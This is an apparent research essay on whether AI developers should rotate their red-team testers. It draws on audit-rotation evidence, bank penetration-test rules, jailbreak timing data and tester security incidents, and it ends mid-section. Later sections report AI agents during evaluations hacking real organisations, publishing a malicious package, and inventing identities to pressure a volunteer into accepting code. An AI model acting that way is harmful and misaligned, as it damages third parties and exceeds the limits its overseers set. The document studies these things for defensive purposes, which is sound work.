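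CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes another US study, co-written by Robert Whited, that compared the years just before and just after mandatory changes. The study also found no improvement in the first year or two.

This is fairly strong evidence that a new partner doesn't make the average American audit better. But it doesn't show that the United States could safely abolish rotation. The partners Gipper and colleagues studied were all subject to the five-year limit, so the study compares early years with late ones and includes no partners who stayed for 15 years. The researchers suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline.

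New partners also needed more time. Audit hours rose in the first year after a change and then fell steadily, while fees fell in the first year and then rose steadily. Quality may have held up only because the audit firms put in the extra hours. The published version of the paper, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, adds that firms prepare for a change by having the new partner "shadow" the old one. Shadowing presumably smooths the handover, but a successor who has spent months learning how the old partner sees the client can't take an entirely fresh look.

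The ninth measure is the closest to what a developer wants from a new red team. It counts announcements of restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. These were more frequent in the two years after a new partner took over, as we'd expect if newcomers were finding mistakes that their predecessors had passed. If the nine measures were independent, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one crossing the usual 5% threshold by luck. But Gipper and colleagues cite a separate study by Laurion and others with a similar result, which makes luck a less likely explanation. A new partner may therefore help uncover old mistakes even if the change does nothing for the quality of an average year's work.

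### Replacing the whole firm

A new lead partner normally inherits the firm's methods and much of its team. A new firm brings its own, so we might expect it to notice more.

In the American data, companies changed audit firms only 431 times in more than 17,900 client-years. In the first year after a switch, the new firm was more likely to report a serious weakness in the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. But PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit. Gipper and colleagues think unfamiliarity with the client may explain both results. A company in trouble may also be more likely to change auditors, so some of these problems may have existed before the change.

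Selection is less of a worry in Europe, where many companies switch audit firms because the law requires it. *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) studied key audit matters, the part of an audit report that describes the areas that needed the most attention. It found signs of a fresh look after a change of firm, whether mandatory or voluntary. Federsel suggests that firms push their auditors towards standard ways of working, and that a single new partner may have limited influence on those standards, partly because firms have to replace senior staff gradually.

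Key audit matters show where an auditor looked, and a new firm can look in different places without finding more errors. Federsel also describes the wider research on rotation as inconclusive. Still, the result gives a developer a reason to consider which organisations its testers come from. If a testing company sends new staff who use the same methods, the developer may get much less variety than the list of names suggests.

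*Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* examines audit partners who returned to a former client after the compulsory gap. Companies were more likely to get their old partner back if the auditors had required larger corrections just before the gap ended. The returning partners then treated these clients more favourably than other partners did, judging by the opinions they issued. This is a correlation, and partners may return for innocent reasons, such as the cost of training someone else. But it suggests that rotation rules should also cover returns. An AI developer with a pool of testers could similarly call back those whose reports it found least troublesome.

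### Every third test at a bank

Bank security tests resemble AI red teaming more than audits do, because the testers attack the systems they are assessing. In threat-led penetration testing, they imitate real attackers and try to reach agreed targets inside a bank's live systems. Only a small group at the bank knows about the test, so the staff who defend the systems respond as they would to a real intrusion.

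The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires large banks and other important financial companies to run such a test at least every three years, unless their supervisor sets a different interval. Many of them may use their own staff as the attackers, but they must hire external testers for every third test. Significant banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use external testers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed standards, counts a mixed team of insiders and outsiders as internal, so such a team doesn't meet the requirement for external testers.

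A company that tests once every three years and uses its own staff whenever the rule allows will be tested by an external team only once every nine years. The rule also doesn't require rotation among outside firms, so a bank could hire the same one for every external test and still comply.

The bank tests have another way to avoid repeating old attacks. For each test, the company must hire an outside threat intelligence provider to study who might attack it and how. This typically takes about four weeks and produces new scenarios for the testers, who have at least 12 weeks to carry out the attack. Even if the same testers return, they start from a new plan based on current threats. An AI developer could copy this without replacing its testers, by paying one group to study how people currently misuse models and another to turn the results into attacks.

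The Commission's standards are much stricter about experience than about novelty. External testers must provide at least five references from earlier penetration or red-team tests. Their team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Together, the team's members must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The bank has to see their CVs and certificates, and the testers need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

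These demands are reasonable when a careless tester could crash a payment system. But they would probably exclude the Melbourne lawyer who performed best in Gray Swan's original arena. A bank that wanted new testers every time would have to choose from established firms. The standards allow a bank to hire less experienced testers in exceptional circumstances, if it takes and records steps to reduce the added risk.

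It is too early to tell whether the third-test rule works. DORA has applied only since January 2025, and a company on the minimum schedule won't reach its third test until the 2030s.

### How much of this applies to red teams?

Auditors rotate mainly because they may become too close to a client. The main reason to rotate a red team is overfitting to testers, which can happen even if the testers have no sympathy for the developer. Testers in a bug bounty earn money by reporting problems, so an auditor's reluctance to report them has no direct equivalent there.

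Familiarity matters more when a tester makes judgements. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier inspections, which found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. An outside assessor who decides whether a model's risk is "low", or how severe a jailbreak is, has similar room to be lenient. The audit evidence applies quite well to these assessors, and a developer has two reasons to replace them, leniency and overfitting. For testers who only submit attacks that someone else grades, the main concern is still overfitting.

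The disappointing American results on audit partner rotation are only weak evidence against rotating red teams. The rule replaces one or two people at the top of a team, while the other members and the firm's methods can stay the same. Auditors also follow detailed professional standards, so two competent auditors should do much the same work. Red teamers have few standards, and one participant can contribute an attack that hundreds of others miss. Replacing a whole red team should therefore change the work more than replacing an audit partner does. Audit research also shows slightly stronger signs of a fresh look after a change of firm than after a change of partner.

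The need for extra hours probably applies more directly to AI red teaming. New testers have to learn how a system works, whatever the reason for bringing them in, so a programme that rotates testers without allowing more time could get worse results than one that keeps the same ones.

For AI red teams, it would make more sense to limit the number of testing rounds than the number of years, because overfitting to testers depends on how often the developer repairs a model against the same people's attacks. Auditors normally check a company's accounts once a year, so an American lead partner completes about five rounds before rotating off. A developer that tests a new model every two months completes five rounds in less than a year.

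A rotation rule for AI could also face a shortage of testers. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, on the effects of the EU's audit rule, says policymakers hoped mandatory changes of auditor would open the market to smaller firms. It also gives an argument for the opposite outcome, which is that large firms have more resources to compete each time a contract becomes available. Far fewer organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous capabilities than can audit a company, so a strict rule might just move the work around the same small group.

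### Do AI rules require rotation?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has the most detailed provisions on outside evaluators. Developers who sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. Developers can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early enough and found nobody qualified.

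The code sets no limit on how long an evaluator may work with the same developer, so a developer could use one qualified organisation for every model and still keep its commitment. The code does require developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and this could bring in new people.

Under another provision, developers agree not to train their models on the inputs or outputs of these post-release tests without the evaluators' permission. This addresses overfitting more directly than a time limit would. A returning evaluator's old attacks are a fairer test of the next model because it hasn't learned from them. The protection is incomplete, since a developer can still read the results and strengthen its safeguards in other ways. Evaluators may also want to give permission, because withholding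 their data could leave a dangerous weakness open for longer.

The United States has only voluntary commitments of this kind. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The December deadline is for appointing auditors and doesn't settle when, if ever, a company has to replace them. If the companies adopted the American limit for lead audit partners, someone they hired this month could stay until December 2031.

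Raji and colleagues discuss rotation for AI auditors. They compared 13 audit schemes in fields from organic food to nursing homes and found rotation requirements in only two, financial statements and California's checks on greenhouse gas emissions. They think the evidence that familiarity makes auditors lenient is strong, but the evidence for mandatory rotation is more mixed because long-serving auditors also gain expertise. They propose an oversight board for AI audits, modelled partly on the PCAOB, rather than a fixed limit on how long auditors can serve. The board could decide whether to require rotation, discipline auditors who break the rules, and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

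*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends a body like the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its summary lists several safeguards for independence, including cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, but rotation isn't among them.

If such a board required rotation, it would have to decide what counts as leaving. CEAOB, which represents European audit supervisors, recommends that an auditor who returns after less than four years should resume the old count of years, and that a merger between audit firms shouldn't reset it. AI testers change employers, and many work as individuals. A tester could keep attacking the same developer's models by moving between companies if the board counted only organisations, and counting only people would let a company keep the contract indefinitely by sending new staff who use the same methods.

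## What is lost when testers change, and how can a programme keep it?

When a developer replaces a tester, it loses that person's knowledge of its systems and a consistent basis for comparing one model with the next. New audit partners needed extra hours in their first year with a client, and new red teamers also have a lot to learn, usually in far less time. Good notes can preserve some of the knowledge, but keeping results comparable across models takes some planning.

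### What a returning tester knows

Four private firms attacked the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has longstanding relationships with these firms because, over several launches, testers get to know its policies, grading criteria and safeguards, and refine their attacks.

Astra's defences show how much a tester has to learn. The model may refuse a harmful request. If it doesn't, a fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) may flag a conversation about biology or hacking and pass it to a second AI model, which can block the answer. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer halfway through. A tester who can tell which layer stopped an attack has a much better idea of what to change. OpenAI gave the four firms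 feedback on this, but newcomers would still have to learn how to use it.

Some of a veteran tester's knowledge goes out of date even if they stay. OpenAI trains separate classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity, because the patterns differ between models. A returning tester will probably still know the policies and the general layout of the defences, but a blind spot they found in one model's classifiers may not exist in the next model's.

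How much a newcomer's learning time matters depends heavily on the length of the test. Charnock and colleagues found that the time outside evaluators get ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Suppose a newcomer needs two days to learn the system and a veteran needs half a day. In a five-day test, the newcomer has 3 days left for attacks and the veteran has 4.5, so the newcomer must find flaws 1.5 times as fast to keep up. In a 20-day test, they have 18 and 19.5 days, and the newcomer needs to be only about 8% faster. A developer that wants new testers should give them longer, or let them practise on the previous model before the test begins.

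Longer tests also let evaluators design methods for the particular model, fix mistakes and run tests again, according to Charnock and colleagues. But they occupy the developer's staff and can interfere with the release schedule. The paper suggests saving time by appointing one person to handle communication with the evaluators and by using standard terms to reduce negotiation.

Some testers are hard to replace. The Frontier Model Forum warns that few organisations can assess models rigorously and securely, and that people who combine deep subject knowledge with skill at drawing out a model's abilities are scarce. A developer that drops a good biosecurity tester for variety may not find another.

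Records can preserve part of what a programme loses when a tester leaves. OpenAI asks its testers to submit the full course of each attack so that it can reproduce the result. A successor may find the tester's failed attempts, software and log of hours just as useful. But the successor won't learn why the tester thought of trying a particular attack, even from complete records.

### Ten minutes, seven hours, six hours

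UK AISI has the best public record of one organisation attacking many models over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they had attacked, but that doing so was taking longer. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes, while the later one took more than seven hours.

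A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. But the two tests involved different kinds of work, so the difference may not be due to the models alone. In the first test, the expert looked up and applied a publicly known flaw, which any competent newcomer might have done about as quickly. In the second, the expert had to invent an attack, and a different expert could easily have taken two hours or 20.

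The 2026 figures are even harder to fit into a single trend. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives a figure of about six hours for getting hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and probably describes the same test. The earlier seven-hour test concerned biology, which developers defend more heavily, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards have weakened. UK AISI often finds other kinds of harmful request much easier to unlock, so six hours for hacking may well be progress.

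Models from different developers also differ greatly in how well they resist attack at any one time. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team, the latest models from different companies take from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak. A trend based on the best-defended systems would therefore look very different from one based on the rest. Adjusting for general ability cannot correct for a change of model either. Using data from Gray Swan's contest on AI agents, UK AISI found that models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

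The team has also changed, because UK AISI's testers have had years of practice and have built better tools. The Star describes a custom algorithm that sends a model thousands of automated prompts after the model refuses a request. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the team was working twice as fast by the time of the seven-hour test, the earlier team would have needed 14 hours, and the safeguards had actually improved about 80-fold.

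Overfitting to testers would push the figure the other way. It could build up over many launches, because OpenAI describes its biological testing with UK AISI as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any single launch. If repairs aimed at UK AISI's attacks slowed UK AISI's testers four times as much as they slowed other attackers, a 40-fold increase for UK AISI would mean only a 10-fold increase for the others. With both effects, the true figure would be 40 × 2 ÷ 4 = 20. These multipliers are guesses, because nobody has measured either effect, but both are plausible and neither is obviously small.

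Luck also affects how long an attack takes. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour of work. If two equally good testers attack two equally strong systems, the probability that one particular tester takes at least *r* times as long as the other is 1/(1 + *r*). A gap of at least threefold, in either direction, would then occur half the time. A gap of at least 40-fold would occur about 5% of the time, so luck alone is a poor explanation for UK AISI's result, even though the institute picked this pair to illustrate progress. The later system's safeguards were very probably stronger, but how much stronger is much less certain.

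A good reason to keep a standing team is that it makes this kind of record possible. If UK AISI had sent unrelated teams to test the two systems, differences between the teams could also explain the gap.

### Two teams and two models

Suppose team A finds a universal jailbreak in model 1 after 10 hours. The developer then replaces the whole team, and team B needs 30 hours to find one in model 2. These times are equally consistent with model 2 being three times as hard to break, team B being three times as slow, or any combination of the two that triples the time.

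To tell whether a difference in results comes from the teams or the models, the developer can have each team attack the other model too. For example, team A might need 24 hours on model 2, and team B might need 12 hours on model 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 2 ÷ model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 hours | 24 hours | 2.4 |
| Team B | 12 hours | 30 hours | 2.5 |
| Team B ÷ team A | 1.2 | 1.25 | |

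Both teams took about 2.4 to 2.5 times as long on model 2 as on model 1, and team B took about 1.2 times as long as team A on either model. Most of the original threefold gap therefore came from the difference between the models.

Practice on the first model may have made each team faster on its second attack. A started with model 1 and B with model 2, so practice would lower A's ratio and raise B's. If the true ratio were 2.45 and practice cut the time for the second attack by 20%, A's ratio would be 2.45 × 0.8 = 1.96 and B's would be 2.45 ÷ 0.8 = 3.06. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root gives 2.45 again, so the practice effect cancels out. If both teams had started with model 1, both ratios would have been 1.96, and the developer would have had no sign that practice had lowered them.

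The ratios of 2.4 and 2.5 are so close that practice seems to have made little difference. However, if the developer had strengthened model 2 against A's earlier attack, this would have raised A's ratio and could have hidden the benefit of practice. A third team could help tell these explanations apart. It would also attack model 1 and then model 2, but the developer wouldn't see its findings on model 1 before finishing model 2. This team would get the same practice as A without facing repairs aimed at its own attacks.

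Even three teams are few, and one of them may happen to be good at breaking one of the models. A developer would do better to recruit more testers and randomly choose which model each one attacks first, so that any such strengths are spread by chance. Under the constant-chance assumption above, about 16 testers would each have to attack both models, working alone, before a ratio of 2.45 could be clearly distinguished from luck. A developer should therefore expect results from two real teams to be much noisier than the figures in the table.

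This design also requires the old model to remain available with its original safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue for giving outsiders continued access to models after newer ones replace them, so that others can repeat the tests. Developers that change their filters every few weeks would have to save a working copy of the whole system.

### Four ways to fill twelve places

Most developers can't run an experiment that size for every model release, but they can choose a rotation that leaves some basis for comparison. Suppose a developer has places for 12 testers in each of six rounds. The table compares a fixed team with three kinds of rotation.

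| Arrangement | Different people over six rounds | Testers in each later round who attacked the previous model | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same 12 | 12 | 12 | Six rounds |
| Replace all 12 each round | 72 | None | One round |
| Replace the four longest-serving each round | 32 | 8 | Three rounds |
| Keep a standing team of eight and add four fresh testers each round | 32 | 8 | Six rounds for the standing team, one for the others |

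Full replacement brings in the most people, but every round starts from nothing, and no tester has attacked two successive models. It also needs 72 qualified people, which might be possible for ordinary chatbot failures but hardly for biological weapons, where there are so few experts.

Staggered replacement and a standing team with fresh testers look the same in the middle two columns, but they differ in how testers build and use experience. With staggered replacement, newcomers stay for three rounds and use what they learn about the system in each one, but nobody stays long enough for the developer to spend years adapting to them. With a standing team, eight people build up six rounds of experience, while each fresh tester learns the system for a single round and then leaves.

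The standing team gives a longer record, and comparing its results with those of the fresh testers provides a regular check on overfitting. Staggered replacement provides a weaker check, because newcomers soon become veterans and may adopt their colleagues' methods even sooner. A developer that publishes safety trends should probably prefer the standing team with fresh testers. One that mainly wants a steady supply of ideas and can't persuade experts to learn its systems for a single round would do better with staggered replacement.

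A fresh team of four may also find nothing simply because it is so small. A developer could instead bring in 12 fresh testers every second or third round. This costs about the same, but a new weakness might go unnoticed for longer. Each newcomer is also one more person with access to sensitive systems, which is a reason to change testers less where a leak would do the most harm.

### When to hand over the list of known flaws

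The Frontier Model Forum advises giving adversarial testers documentation of known vulnerabilities. This makes sense if the aim is to find as many new flaws as possible in a few days, but testers who have read the documentation are no longer a fresh team, so the developer has to decide when to share it.

The Forum recommends the documentation alongside clear definitions of acceptable and unacceptable content, but a developer could share the two at different times. Newcomers need the content definitions, the grading criteria and the interface instructions from the first day, and none of these reveals how earlier testers' attacks worked. The list of attacks can wait until the newcomers have submitted a first report.

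In a ten-day test, for example, a fresh team might work for six days without the list of earlier findings, report what it has found, and then work for four days with the list. The developer can compare the team's ideas from the first six days with those of earlier testers. If both groups separately found a flaw that is still open, that is evidence that real attackers could find it too, and the amount of overlap can help estimate how many flaws remain. Once the team has the list, it can stop repeating old work and try to get around the repairs, which is the task the list helps with most.

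The standing team, and any of the developer's staff who might hint that an idea has been tried, should stay out of the newcomers' discussions until then. Asking the newcomers what they have already read would also help, since some of the earlier attacks may be public.

Sometimes the developer should share everything immediately. If it has just repaired a dangerous flaw and wants to know whether the repair works, it should give the testers the original attack. If the testers have only two or three days before a release, working without the list at first may leave them too little time for anything else. No developer should leave a serious flaw unrepaired just to see whether a second team will find it.

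### Can software do the repeat testing?

Much of a standing team's work is trying old attacks on new models, which software can do cheaply. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company retests all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure its safeguards still cover them, and also runs new attacks with its latest automated attackers.

Testing GPT-6 Astra with old jailbreaks revealed no material weakening. Systematic variations on established attacks produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's test of hacking ability. But when the automated attackers searched for new techniques, they found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI measured success slightly differently for each type of test, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Still, the pattern resembles the hundred-family example after its first round of repairs.

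The four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This could be because the safeguards were strong or because OpenAI had adapted to firms it had worked with for years. The automated attackers' success doesn't show which explanation is right, because they could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see through the company's public products. They also used a lot of computing power, including an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip just to run Astra for one measured part of the search.

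An automated attacker can also provide the consistent baseline that is lost when testers rotate. A developer can save one version and run it hundreds of times on both the old and the new model. The attacker stays the same between runs unless someone retrains it, so practice and changes in the team can't distort the comparison.

The choice of attacks can still skew a comparison between models. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI notes that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attackers instructed to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. Suppose two equally robust models each fail against a different, unrelated 10% of all possible attacks. If a test contains only attacks that beat the older model, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 90%.

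OpenAI has other evidence that Astra's improvement was real. Automated attackers that adapted to each model's answers were also less successful against Astra, as were 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026. Given 15 attempts per scenario, these attacks had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Software can also stand in for a fresh team, but only if the developer hasn't already trained the model on its attacks. For Astra's fixed tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. The attackers that adapted over several turns were also new to Astra's training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the ones it had trained against. Such attackers are the closest automated equivalent of testers whose findings the developer has never seen, and training a new one may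 be much easier than finding another biosecurity expert.

But OpenAI built or chose both sets of attackers, and they may share its assumptions about what an attack looks like. An attacker is also no longer new to the model once the developer has trained on its successful attacks. Outsiders could instead build an automated attacker, as UK AISI has done, and withhold some of its attacks for testing the next model. People on a standing team could then spend less of a short test repeating old work and more of it trying attacks that neither they nor the software had tried.

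## What harm can an outside tester do?

Each time a developer rotates its testers, new people get access to its model, and sometimes to the model's internals or a list of its known flaws. To prevent that access from causing harm, developers vet testers by checking who they are and how well they protect secrets. The harm could come from a tester or from someone who steals a tester's password. It could also come from the model itself, as several organisations discovered in 2026.

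*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence and security think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), sets out what could go wrong. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations, involving 39 experts in total. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders get.

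### Seven threats and one outcome

Two of the threats RUSI lists involve copying a model. In model theft, an attacker gets a working copy, either by taking the model's weights or by training another model on its answers (distillation). In capability reconstruction, the attacker learns enough about the developer's training methods and data to build something similar. RUSI expects both mainly from states and competitors, though criminals or insiders might also try capability reconstruction.

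Model manipulation changes the model, for example by planting a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. The change persists and affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. A jailbreak, which RUSI groups with prompt injection as safeguard bypass, doesn't change the model, and its effect ends with the session.

The other threats are familiar from ordinary computer security. Someone may accidentally expose a confidential file by leaving it in a public folder. A stranger with stolen credentials can use a tester's access. Testers can also keep their access after the test ends if nobody closes their accounts. RUSI treats weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real damage, as a possible outcome of the other threats.

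RUSI gives a real incident for each category, but most have little to do with outside testers. Its example of manipulation is WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that someone built from a model anyone could download. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some of the threats are still hypothetical. Their list is therefore more useful for deciding what to protect than for estimating how often testers cause harm.

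### What each kind of access makes easier

RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The table gives the ratings for five of the eight kinds of access. A dash means RUSI considers the threat not applicable.

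| Threat | Query the model | Read its internals | Change its internals | See test data and results | Use its computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Low |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Safeguard bypass | High | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
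| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access that outlives its purpose | Medium | – | High | – | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. A "high" rating doesn't mean that a leak is likely, or that it would do more damage than a leak where the rating is "medium".

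Safeguard bypass through ordinary queries is rated "high", but getting past safeguards is a red teamer's job. The danger comes afterwards, if the tester hides the jailbreak, publishes it too early or loses the notes. This may be why test results are also rated "high" for accidental exposure. Newcomers who get the developer's list of known flaws could therefore do harm by leaking it, even if they never see the model's weights.

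### Protest, curiosity and carelessness

The best-known leak from a group of approved researchers involved LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta shared in 2023 with researchers it approved case by case. Within days, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread online. Meta told the news site CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*).

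RUSI classes this as accidental exposure, which describes Meta's part fairly well, but whoever posted the link presumably did so deliberately. In a US Senate (2023) letter, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how it had vetted the researchers and whether it had considered giving them access through an interface it controlled. Such an interface would have made a large difference, because a developer can close an account but can't recall a file that strangers have copied.

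In November 2024, artists who were testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, gave the public access to it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reported that they were protesting against what they saw as unpaid publicity work for OpenAI, which had to approve everything they made with the tool. OpenAI ended the leak after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. It was able to do so by suspending the accounts of all the early users, including those who had done nothing wrong.

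The Sora artists were giving feedback on a product rather than red teaming, but red teamers can have grievances too. Background checks would probably have missed the artists' grievance, because the programme itself caused it. Fair pay and freedom to criticise may therefore do more than stricter vetting to prevent a protest leak.

The clearest case of unauthorised access through an evaluator involved Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly combined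 that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company, Mercor, to locate the model.

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, which suggests curiosity, though it may have avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. If the reports are right, vetting the contractor's employee wasn't enough, because people Anthropic had never checked were using the same access.

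An evaluator's carelessness can also give criminals access to a developer's models. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server in March 2026. The login check on the researcher's app failed without warning, which left the server open to the internet. A thief found the server and asked an agent there for its API key, the code that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 in free credits that the developer had given METR.

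Two months later, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to leading models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a route into a database containing some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no evidence that the hackers had used it.

None of these incidents involved an approved tester who stole a model for a foreign state or a competitor. Vetting may have kept such people out, or they may have been careful enough not to get caught.

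### When the tested model does the damage

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases where a model had reached the internet during hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests at Irregular, a security firm. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

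In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, so Claude attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the site hosting it removed it about an hour later. Models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside organisations' systems during tests at Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

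UK AISI had a similar problem, though it had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Vetting would hardly have prevented these incidents, since both organisations were experienced and nobody there meant any harm. The incidents also fall largely outside RUSI's framework, in which Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by models but concentrate on what people do.

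They also make developers alone responsible for technical controls, such as hardware security keys, and give most procedures and contract terms to developers and evaluators jointly. The incidents at METR and Irregular suggest that evaluators need technical duties too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what Anthropic now asks of everyone who tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards:

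- Run the tests in a sealed environment that has no internet access by default, keep API keys outside it, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still works if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes beyond what is allowed.

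Testing a model without internet access may underestimate what it can do, because real attackers have the internet. Anthropic will still consider allowing access if the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside the limits set for the test.

If a developer rotates whole organisations, each new evaluator may bring a test environment with its own mistakes, so the developer would need to check the environment as well as the people.

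### Does rotation make a leak more likely?

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of causing a leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%, with 20 people and about 39% with 100.

The earlier example was a programme with 12 places in each of six rounds. Its chance of a leak is 5.8% if the same 12 people stay throughout, 15% if it replaces four people after each round (32 people in all) and 30% if it replaces all 12 (72 people).

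These figures are based on the assumption that the risk depends on who the person is. That seems reasonable for malice, because a developer that admits 72 people has 72 chances of admitting a thief, however briefly each one stays. The risk from carelessness probably depends more on how long people have access. If the 0.5% applies to each person in each round, 12 people who stay for six rounds carry the same risk as 72 people who stay for one round each. In that case, rotation adds risk only if newcomers make more mistakes because they don't know the procedures.

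This holds only if the developer closes each account when its owner leaves. If every account stays open, full replacement results in 12 open accounts in the first round, 24 in the second and 72 by the sixth. That makes 252 rounds of individual access instead of 72, and raises the chance of a leak from 30% to 72%.

| Arrangement | People | 0.5% risk per person | 0.5% risk per round, accounts closed | 0.5% risk per round, accounts left open |
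|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same 12 | 12 | 5.8% | 30% | 30% |
| Replace four each round | 32 | 15% | 30% | 48% |
| Replace all 12 each round | 72 | 30% | 30% | 72% |

Credentials that expire automatically are more useful to a programme that rotates its testers than to one with a fixed team. But expiry doesn't erase a former tester's knowledge of a jailbreak or recover weights that someone has downloaded.

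### Narrower access and better logs

Narrower access means fewer people can leak the most dangerous material. If only 10 of 100 testers can use a version without safeguards, the chance that someone leaks that version falls from 39% to about 5%. The other 90 could still leak something, but it would be less harmful. Narrow access limited the harm when METR's key was stolen. The researcher had no access to sensitive models, so the thief got access only to models that were already public.

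Logging mostly limits how long a leak lasts. If the thief used METR's credits at a steady rate, METR lost about $29,000 worth a day, so an alert on the first day would have prevented most of the loss. METR said it missed the theft partly because its normal work also uses models heavily and produces many odd errors. It also had no spending limit, since the credits were free. It has since added alerts for unusual use and shortened the life of its credentials.

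Records don't help until someone examines them properly. UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unauthorised activity had started three days earlier. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident, dating from January, in those transcripts (Anthropic, 2026).

### Why leaks aren't independent

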